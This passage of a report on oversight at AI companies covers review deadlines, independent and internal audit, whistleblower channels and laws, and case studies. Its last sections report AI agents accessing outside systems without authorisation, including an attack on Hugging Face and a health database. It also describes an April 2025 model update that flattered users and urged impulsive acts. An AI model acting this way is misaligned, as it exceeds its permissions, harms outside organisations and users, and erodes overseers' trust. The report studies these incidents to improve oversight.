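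The FDA withdraws few drugs, so that estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 1.3 to 27.8, and reclassifying a handful of drugs can change the result. FDA staff disputed the data and argued that the link did not hold up once they had corrected the errors. In 2012, a further analysis by Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. But difficult applications may take longer to review and so end up close to the deadline, whatever pressure the reviewers feel.

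The research moderately supports the idea that reviewers decide less carefully when time is short. It also complicates the argument about discretion, because the deadline was a rule that fixed when the FDA should decide but left the decision to its judgement. An AI company sets a similar deadline when it schedules its safety review for the week before a launch. It could instead postpone the launch whenever the reviewers need more time.

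### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

The best evidence that independence changes what reviewers report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories had to commission environmental audits, but they chose and paid the auditors themselves, so an auditor who reported too much pollution could lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They left one randomly chosen group of factories under the old system. For the others, they picked the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated some of the auditors' measurements, a practice called back-checking. In the second year, these auditors also received a bonus for accuracy.

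Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For particulates, they reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Their better reports also led the factories they audited to cut pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

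Many auditors worked under both systems, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, and had been adjusting their reports to suit the people who paid them.

The experiment cannot show which part of the new system produced the result, because all the auditors under that system were randomly assigned, paid centrally and back-checked, and the bonus came later. An AI company that introduced only one of these measures might not get the same result. The factories also faced a regulator that could fine them or shut them down, so they had a reason to cut pollution once the reports were accurate. By contrast, no regulator has to act on the opinion of an AI company's outside reviewer.

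Back-checks also need something that a second person can measure again. Another team could repeat the imagined company's test with ten attempts and compare the results. A judgement that a novice could not have used the model's answer would be much harder to back-check, because two honest experts might disagree.

### Internal audit

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that AI companies should copy an arrangement common in other industries. The teams that build a product manage its risks day to day, and a separate risk team advises and challenges them. Internal audit checks whether both are effective and reports directly to the board, so senior managers cannot simply overrule it.

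An internal auditor in the imagined company could compare the number of attempts in the test plan with the number in the records without being a biologist. They might find that testers had allowed only one attempt on each of the last three models. The auditor could notice this even if everyone on the team had come to consider it normal, because they would be checking the work against the written plan.

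Random internal audits are better at catching habits than isolated mistakes. If testers cut corners on one test in ten, an auditor who checks 20 tests at random will find at least one case about 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). If only one test out of 200 is flawed, the same 20 checks will find it just 10 per cent of the time. Internal audit is therefore a good way to detect normalisation of deviance, but a company would still need the tester to report a single bad test.

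Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers may capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise a bad practice. Auditors who know little about AI might check that every form was complete and miss that the test was too easy. Anthropic commits to regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy, but does not require the reviewers to be independent of the executives who approve releases.

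### Outside reviewers at AI companies

Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports address some of the problems in Gujarat. The company chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must approve the choice. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people conducting the review, and everyone above them in their organisation, may not have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there.

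Anthropic defines such relationships as family, romance or a shared home, which leaves out friends and former colleagues. It also says reviewers should not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. An organisation that earned most of its income from AI companies might meet that standard and still be reluctant to lose them as clients. The LTBT could refuse to approve it, but only Anthropic can propose another, whereas the factories in Gujarat had no say in who audited them.

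The reviewers see almost everything in the risk report. Anthropic may withhold material only when the law requires it or to protect its legal rights. The reviewers assess the company's reasoning and redactions. They may publish their disagreements, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they do not reveal confidential information.

Unless the LTBT requests a review, one is compulsory only when two conditions are met: Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated research, and the public report leaves out important information. Williams and Freund call these conditions narrow. Either of the two executives, the board, or the LTBT can decide that the report leaves out important information, so an executive who wants to avoid a review cannot block it at that stage. But Anthropic itself decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

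The larger weakness is that an outside reviewer reads a report that someone inside has already condensed, which is the problem Vaughan found at NASA. Anthropic expects to spend some time on follow-up questions, but a reviewer who doesn't know about the tester's note is unlikely to ask about it. Anthropic does not promise to show outside reviewers the internal comments on the draft. It could make the reviews more useful by sharing them without the commenters' names.

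Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, could see test results before anyone summarises them. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to admit such evaluators and have since announced first steps, but it is too soon to know whether the evaluators will find problems that the companies' own staff missed.

An evaluator who works close to a project can become less independent over time. An outsider who shares an office with the testers for a year may come to accept their habits, as NASA's engineers accepted damaged seals. Companies could reduce this risk by rotating evaluators and having a different organisation repeat some of their tests.

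By December 2026, METR's review of Anthropic's section on automated research was the clearest example of an outside review producing a public disagreement, but a single review of one section cannot show that outside review works in general.

Most other arrangements for outside scrutiny have not yet been put into practice. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 provides for an external auditor and a board committee, but the Associated Press described it as a form of self-policing. An Illinois audit requirement takes effect in 2028. A legal duty would be harder for a company to abandon than a voluntary one, but it would still matter who chose the auditor and whether anyone repeated the auditor's checks.

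### Do outsiders make staff more guarded?

A tester may speak less freely to someone who can publish a critical report than to a colleague. If staff record less because outsiders will read their notes, the company's executives will also learn less.

Boeing provides some evidence for this worry. According to House committee findings quoted by AirInsight, one authorised representative raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA. In its 2021 letter, reported by HeraldNet, the FAA wrote that Boeing's culture "appears to hamper" open communication between these employees and the agency. But the employees may have mainly feared their own managers, in which case removing the outsider would not have made them more candid.

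Suppose that staff normally report 70 per cent of dangers, but only 56 per cent once outsiders are present. To make up for the loss, the outsiders would have to find about 32 per cent of the unreported dangers (0.14 ÷ 0.44). Reviewers who only read a finished report would struggle to do this, but embedded evaluators who could run their own tests might manage it easily because they would rely much less on what others chose to tell them.

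A company can also make talking to a reviewer less conspicuous. If reviewers routinely speak to every tester, managers cannot tell who raised a problem. Reviewers can also take the number of attempts directly from the test records, so that testers do not have to accuse anyone.

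## Do protected reporting channels bring risks to light?

An outside reviewer could find the missing attempts by checking the test records, without the tester's help. If nobody checks, the tester has to report them, and may first want to know what happens to people who report problems. Companies therefore set up protected reporting channels, which usually let staff report anonymously and forbid managers to retaliate. Frontier AI companies began to publish the rules for their channels only after a dispute at OpenAI in 2024.

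### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn

Until that year, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that the company said it was removing some of the more onerous language.

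Former employees no longer depend on the company's managers for pay or promotion, so they may be freer to speak than current employees. The agreements took away much of that freedom.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks that worried the signatories didn't involve any. Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* lists some of their demands, including anonymous channels to the board and regulators, and no retaliation against people who go public after other channels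 have failed.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a board committee for safety and security, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The hotline had opened in April, two months before the letter. But its reports went to the company, and the signatories also wanted a way to reach someone outside it.

In July, whistleblowers complained about the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports their allegations that OpenAI could penalise staff for raising concerns with federal regulators and made them waive their right to whistleblower payments. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) then wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures. That October, OpenAI (2024) published its first *Raising Concerns Policy*, which made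 staff responsible for reporting suspected misconduct.

Anthropic promises in its current Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) not to use non-disparagement terms, including those in exit agreements, in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. If an agreement includes a non-disparagement clause, the employee may still raise those concerns and tell others that the clause exists.

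### Following a concern through Anthropic

Suppose the tester works at Anthropic, and a draft risk report says the team allowed ten attempts when it allowed one. The RSP requires risk reports to document the company's evaluations and their results, so a false description of a test could breach the policy.

The tester could begin by asking about the problem informally. In February 2026, Anthropic updated its noncompliance reporting policy to add a way for staff to make informal inquiries about possible breaches. An inquiry does not by itself start an investigation, because the company's commitment to investigate applies to reports. This makes sense if the drafter has just copied a number from an older document and will correct it that afternoon. Staff would also ask fewer questions if every question put a colleague under investigation. But if an official wrongly reassures the tester, the matter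 may end there, and the board might never learn that anyone asked.

If the answer is unsatisfactory, the tester can file a formal report, anonymously or by name. Anthropic promises staff a choice of recipients, including the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. The policy version published in December 2025 used an outside supplier's platform, NAVEX, for anonymous reports, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). AIWI is a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies and campaigns for stronger protection.

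Whoever receives the report must first work out whether it concerns the RSP. Anthropic handles other kinds of misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published when AIWI wrote. A false number of attempts probably qualifies, so the RSO or another leader would investigate. They could compare the draft with the test records without knowing the tester's name. Anthropic commits to proportionate corrective action if the allegation is true. It also documents the report and its findings.

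The board receives an update every quarter on all such reports, including those the investigator could not substantiate. This is a useful safeguard because an RSO who wrongly dismissed a complaint would still have to account for it. But a report that arrives the day after an update could take three months to reach the board, and the RSP does not require the company to delay a release until the investigation ends. The company must tell the board promptly only if it has substantiated the report and found a material safety risk. It may then tell the public too.

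If the tester suspects that the RSO knew the number was false and approved the report anyway, the RSP requires at least one recipient of the complaint to be a board member. Under the December 2025 version, complaints about the RSO went to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who sits on the board and is the chief executive's sister, so a board member may not be independent of management. The RSP has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, though staff can choose another recipient. The RSO also normally interprets the policy, so an executive investigating the RSO may have to decide whether to accept the RSO's reading of the rule.

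Now suppose the draft correctly states that the team allowed one attempt. The RSP does not set a number of attempts, so the tester could believe the model was dangerous and still have no breach to report. Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes two other channels, an emergency system for incidents involving harmful use and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. Anthropic calls only the noncompliance channel anonymous. The tester could also comment on the draft, but the executives do not have to answer.

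The 2026 rewrite widened this gap. Under the old policy, releasing a model that had crossed a high threshold without the matching safeguards could have been a breach, which any employee could have reported. Anthropic can now often make the same release after publishing a candid risk report, so an employee who thinks the decision is reckless may have no breach to report through the noncompliance channel.

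### What other companies offer

OpenAI's revised policy covers more. In January 2026, the company added a category for "AI Safety Concerns", which includes emerging risks from new abilities and gaps in testing, even if nobody has broken a rule (OpenAI, 2026). Under this category, the tester could report that one attempt was too few. The policy also protects people who refuse to take part in misconduct.

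OpenAI's policy treats reports of misconduct differently from reports of safety concerns. An employee who reports misconduct should get an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days, and investigators gather documents and interview those involved. The Compliance team and relevant experts review safety concerns, but this review is "not considered a formal investigation". An intentional breach of the company's AI safety rules counts as misconduct, but the policy lists noncompliance with the *Preparedness Framework* among the safety concerns. A report about an evaluator who misread the test plan would therefore probably lead to a review, while a report about one who knowingly ignored it would probably lead to an investigation.

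The reviewers try to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. In the imagined company, they would find the problem, because the executives did not know about repeated attempts. Compliance could then take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. If the executives had known and gone ahead anyway, Compliance might conclude that they made a legitimate business decision and close the case. OpenAI warns staff that not every concern will be resolved to their complete satisfaction.

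AIWI had criticised OpenAI's 2024 policy and sent its findings to the company, which replied that it was already revising the policy. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new version wholly or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. It still found no right of appeal and little evidence that Compliance was independent of executives. It also pointed out that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court. Most US technology companies reserve the right to dismiss staff at will, which can override the promises in their policies.

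Outsiders know much less about the other companies. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked several of them whether they had a whistleblowing policy. xAI answered that it had one but kept it private because it applied only to xAI employees, and the Chinese company Zhipu declined to answer (*Indicator Survey Responses 01*, 2025). Neither had changed its answer by November, when the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) also recorded Anthropic's policy as private. Anthropic published its policy in December. AIWI wrote then that Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and the French developer Mistral had published nothing or only fragments.

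A private policy could protect staff as well as a public one, but people considering a job offer can't read it, and experts can't point out its gaps the way AIWI did with OpenAI's. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI said that one company had responded to its campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

### Protection under California law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a death caused by losing control of a model. The tester would probably be protected, but a contractor or a sales manager who heard about the test probably would not.

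These employees may report that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The act protects employees who go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but not those who go to a newspaper.

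The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what they report. In Karnofsky's grey zone, the tester may have only a doubt, and a court might decide that a doubt about nine missing attempts did not meet the standard of a specific and substantial danger. The law therefore protects people with strong evidence most firmly, although a company may most need to hear from people who have noticed something odd and want another test.

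Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They do not have to share a report with an officer or director it accuses. AIWI could not find the monthly updates or the quarterly reports in OpenAI's January policy. OpenAI may provide them anyway, and the law requires them whether or not they are in the policy.

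Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53, and describes the RSP as voluntary. Breaching the RSP alone may therefore not violate the act. Unless the tester could also point to a catastrophic danger, they might have to rely on Anthropic's promise not to retaliate.

### Protection in the EU and in a proposed US law

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects many more people. The European appendix to OpenAI's policy lists former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders among them. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. The directive also protects people who go public in some circumstances, for example if an authority has failed to act in time or they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger.

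Since August 2026, this protection has extended to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened an online tool that lets people who work with an AI developer send the office encrypted, anonymous reports. The act requires developers of the most capable models to use up-to-date evaluation methods, so a poor enough test might be a breach. That would help a tester who could find no broken rule in the company's own policy.

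The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as reminding staff of the whistleblower policy every year and making it easy to find. Another sign is that the company does not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about serious risks from its models, if they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. This covers risks as well as breaches, which is close to what the Right to Warn signatories wanted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

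The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Grassley introduced a bill on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). In late September 2026, he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending on 5 November.

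The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. The last category could cover the tester even if the company had followed every rule. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the bill could leave out evaluators a company contracts to test its models, and employees who report breaches of state AI laws. An employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would then depend on California law for protection.

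California's rules may not last either. In June 2026, the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) combined a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers with wider rules for frontier models. Obernolte and his co-author, Lori Trahan, later split the draft into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, one of them would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

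### Do hotlines work elsewhere?

A 2020 study by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined more than a million internal reports at US public companies, using confidential records from NAVEX, the supplier of Anthropic's anonymous platform. Companies faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in fines and settlements where staff used the system more. In an earlier account of the research, Stubben and Welch associated a one-standard-deviation increase in use with about 7 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and 20 per cent lower settlements over three years.

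The study is good evidence that a large number of hotline reports is not necessarily a bad sign. It does not establish that hotlines prevent wrongdoing, because companies that treat staff well may both receive more reports and break fewer laws. Many of the reports also concern matters that most employees can recognise, such as harassment or expense claims. Lawsuits are a poor measure for frontier AI because a dangerous model that has not yet hurt anyone may never lead to one.

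In a 2010 study, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined who uncovered 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They credited employees with about 17 per cent of detections, more than auditors (10 per cent) or the SEC (7 per cent).

Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public, 82 per cent said that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. That figure is based on a small group's own accounts. Some of them may have been named only because they fought a dismissal, so the figure could miss employees who reported quietly and kept their jobs. The study also covers only frauds that came to light.

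Financial rewards seemed to help uncover fraud. Employees uncovered 41 per cent of fraud cases in healthcare, where they can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. SB 53 offers no such reward.

AIWI cites SEC figures that could deter people from using internal channels. About 75 per cent of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95 per cent of those in documented retaliation cases. The second figure would be high even if internal reporting carried no extra risk, because internal reporting is so common. If the two figures described the same population, internal reporters would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation ((0.95 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.25)). But successful cases may differ from the rest, and a company cannot easily retaliate against someone who has never raised a concern with it.

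US law gives employees another reason to hesitate. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main law on reports to the SEC, does not protect people from retaliation if they report only inside their company. An employee who follows the company's advice to speak to a manager first may therefore have less protection than one who goes straight to the SEC. AIWI recommends talking to an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern.

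The evidence from AI companies themselves is thin. *Call on AI Companies*, part of AIWI's campaign, reports that many of the current and former insiders interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". These interviews show what some people fear, but AIWI looks for people with concerns and may hear less from those who are satisfied. In mid-2026, AIWI was still collecting responses to a larger survey developed with Coventry University.

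### Can a report be anonymous if five people know?

An anonymous platform can hide the reporter's name and computer, but the content of a report may still identify them. If only five people knew how many attempts the team had allowed, a manager who guessed at random among them would be right one time in five.

A manager would usually have some evidence about who made a report. If the tester had already raised the problem in a meeting, the manager might think the tester was ten times as likely to have reported it as each of the other four. The manager would then put the chance that the tester wrote the report at about 71 per cent (10 ÷ 14). OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns through normal discussion first, and Anthropic offers an informal inquiry. Both are sensible ways to settle most questions, but an employee who tries them first may lose much of their anonymity if they later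 file a report.

A tester could leave identifying details out of a report, such as the name of the test. But OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague. For example, a report that some biological tests were too easy would protect the tester but give the investigator almost nothing to check.

A reporter is harder to identify when more people know the facts. If 200 employees could see the number of attempts, even someone the manager thought ten times as likely to report as anyone else would have only about a 5 per cent chance of being the author (10 ÷ 209). Anthropic shares its unredacted risk report with at least 200 staff, which therefore protects people who object to something in it but does less for a tester who objects to something the drafter left out.

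Staff who are unsure whether a concern is serious can also get outside advice before reporting it. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. An expert could tell the tester whether ten attempts is a reasonable standard, but could not find out what the team had done.

Confidentiality rules limit how much outsiders can help. When OpenAI (2026) published its revised policy, it repeated that current and former staff may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects. The best proof that a model can help make a weapon may also be dangerous to publish. A former tester could therefore say publicly that a test was inadequate but be unable to show why.

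### What a low number of reports means

A low count of noncompliance reports, like a low count of reported drug errors in hospitals, can mean few problems or little trust in the channel. Suppose one company has ten breaches in a year and its staff have a 10 per cent chance of reporting each one. The chance that it receives no reports is about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). If another company has a single breach, which staff have a 70 per cent chance of reporting, its chance of receiving no reports is 30 per cent. A director who knew only that no reports had come in could hardly tell which company had more breaches.

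AIWI suggests that companies also publish how many of the people who report concerns stay anonymous, how many suffer retaliation and how satisfied they are with the process. A high share of anonymous reports may be a sign of fear, especially if the share is rising. Anthropic has committed to monitoring how well staff comply with its noncompliance policy. During an earlier review, it informally gave METR some information about how the channel was used. AIWI wants Anthropic to publish such figures regularly.

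The board would learn more from checks that do not depend on volunteers. Suppose internal auditors find eight breaches, two of which staff had already reported. That suggests staff report about a quarter of breaches. If staff filed six valid reports that year, the company probably had about 24 breaches (6 ÷ 0.25). The estimate would be rough with numbers this small, and too low if auditors and staff tended to notice the same obvious problems.

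## What recorded cases at AI companies show

Outsiders can study only the cases that became public through leaks, company statements or visible failures, while an auditor inside a company can estimate how many breaches its staff failed to report. For each public case, outsiders need to know who noticed the problem, when it reached someone with authority, who decided what to do and what the company changed. The company is often the only source for this information.

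### The test of GPT-4 in India

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI established a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. Microsoft writes that the companies set capability thresholds that would trigger a review, and that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, went through the process.

But Microsoft also tried the unreleased model on users of its Bing search engine in India, without the joint board's clearance and reportedly against OpenAI's advice. The Indian news outlet Madhyamam reports this, citing an investigation by the *New Yorker*. A Microsoft spokesperson told the *New York Times* that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had.

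Tasha McCauley, a director of OpenAI, heard about the test informally after a board meeting where Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI's leaders did not learn about the test at the time, though someone at the company knew enough about the plan to advise against it. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations, according to Windows Central. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

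Microsoft confirmed that the test took place. The account of what OpenAI's leaders and directors knew comes from journalists' sources, and it is unclear whether either company changed anything afterwards.

The case somewhat supports central approval, but only if the central body controls access to the model. Microsoft already had GPT-4 and could run the test whether or not the board agreed. The case offers little evidence on whether heavy consequences silence staff, because OpenAI reportedly objected and Microsoft went ahead anyway.

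### One week to test GPT-4o

In spring 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in about a week. Before the tests began, it had already invited employees to a launch party. Three people told the *Washington Post* that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush a new testing procedure to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. They spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation.

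One source said of OpenAI's safety testing for GPT-4o, "We basically failed at the process," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. A representative of the preparedness team agreed that the launch date had squeezed the tests and said OpenAI was "rethinking our whole way of doing it", according to Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. An OpenAI spokesperson admitted that the launch was stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*.

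Both sides therefore accept that the schedule was hard on the team. They disagree about whether it made the tests worse, and nobody has shown that the team missed a dangerous ability in the model. It is also unclear whether anyone asked the leaders for more time before the launch, or whether people complained only afterwards.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes a much longer exercise, in which more than 100 outside testers had access to versions of the model from early March to late June. The *Post*'s sources were talking about the separate procedure for catastrophic risks, so the two accounts are consistent. The outside testing continued for weeks after the launch, so its last results came too late to affect the original decision. Some of the later testing may have concerned features OpenAI had not yet released.

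The case resembles the drug approvals that bunched up before the FDA's deadlines. It only weakly supports a rule that guarantees testers a minimum amount of time, because the main evidence is anonymous and the effect on the results is unknown. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's rethink helped. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that some unnamed OpenAI researchers have since said the company no longer tests rigorously for risks such as biological weapons.

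### The shortfalls Anthropic disclosed

In October 2024, Anthropic publicly reported four ways it had fallen short of its policy during the first year. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques. Staff had also replaced the tasks the policy named for testing a model's autonomy with ones they believed were better, though the policy could be read as requiring an update first. In another area, they had not designed the tests to establish a safety margin meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic said its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence, so staff had relied on observation and rough estimates.

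Anthropic compiled this list itself and judged that every item posed minimal risk. An internal capability report had already disclosed the missing techniques. The company does not explain who noticed the other three problems, when its executives heard about them, or whether anyone proposed holding back a model until staff had repeated the tests.

Anthropic responded to three of the four cases by changing or clarifying the policy. It lengthened the testing interval, removed the ambiguity about autonomy tasks and noted in the new text that the margin was hard to predict. In the fourth case, which involved missing techniques, it began to track the gaps. The company concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better way to track compliance.

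A critic could call this normalisation of deviance, since staff departed from a rule and the company then changed it. But some of the old rules, such as the three-month deadline, needed fixing. A director could try to distinguish a needed fix from normalisation of deviance by asking whether Anthropic would have chosen the new rule if it had always complied with the old one.

The disclosure is weak evidence that people report more candidly when little depends on the report. Anthropic admitted to faults that it considered almost harmless and that did not require it to withdraw a model, so the admission is poor evidence of what it would have done about a serious finding.

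### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of a launch that went ahead despite testers' doubts. Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could affect users' mental health.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training. The company rates a model's answers using several reward signals, then adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the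 user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

Staff then checked the finished model. It generally did well on automated tests, including tests of its behaviour. The safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm by malicious users. The small number of people who used the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour felt slightly off.

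None of these testers explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. But OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. That work was not yet part of the launch process, so no launch test measured sycophancy.

Testers' doubts about the update reached the people who decided to launch it. OpenAI writes that it had to choose whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and that it launched because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. It does not say who made the decision, how many testers had doubts, or whether any of them asked for a delay.

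A vague doubt can deserve more weight than it seems to. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers feel something is off with half of the faulty updates and a tenth of the sound ones. When testers report such a feeling, the chance of a fault rises from 10 per cent to about 36 per cent (0.05 ÷ 0.14). Good test scores should lower that chance only to the extent that the tests can detect the fault. If 80 per cent of faulty updates pass the tests, compared with 95 per cent of sound ones, a pass lowers the chance only to about 32 per cent. The user trial may have deserved even less weight, since people who enjoy flattery will tend to rate a flattering model highly.

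These figures are invented. The real ones would depend on how often the testers had felt the same way about an update that turned out to be fine, which OpenAI's account does not cover. OpenAI had released only five major updates of this kind in about a year, so even a complete record would have been short.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, it was clear the model was not behaving as the company wanted. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the damage, then spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the earlier version.

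The company also promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and hallucination (making things up), as reasons to stop a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the user trial looked good. It planned to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and user trial overrule the vibe checks. If OpenAI's account is right, the testers had voiced their doubts, so a failure to report was not the main problem. A binding gate based on test scores would not have helped, because the scores were good. The case better supports giving a tester the right to delay a release for a few days while someone investigates. That support is limited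 because the testers had not identified the fault and might have spent the time looking at tone instead. OpenAI also expected the update to be fairly subtle, and the testers might have been more reluctant to voice doubts that could have stopped the company's work for months.

### How long companies took to notice the 2026 incidents

Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 attack on its systems four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI made its finding on 20 July.

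OpenAI therefore discovered the attack about a week after it ended. An employee may have seen a warning sign earlier and kept quiet, but the delay could also have occurred even if staff were candid, because nobody had noticed anything to report. OpenAI then placed wide restrictions on its research. This shows that a company will sometimes make a large sacrifice after a public failure, but not that it would have done so in response to a tester's warning.

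OpenAI also began to review its models' past activity. By 23 October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company presumably missed many of these incidents when they happened, since it needed to search for them afterwards.

Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that an experimental model accessed an Australian health system database. How soon a company discovers such access depends largely on its monitoring, while how soon it then warns the government depends on escalation. Rai doesn't give dates for the discovery or the warning, so the report establishes that OpenAI's controls failed but not whether anyone was slow to pass on the news.

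Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic in which test versions of their models accessed outside platforms. Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July, Anthropic disclosed breaches of three organisations during tests dating back to April. That was at least three months after the earliest breach. If staff noticed it in April, reporting was very slow, but if nobody noticed until July, the fault was in monitoring. The disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, which may have prompted Anthropic to look for breaches.

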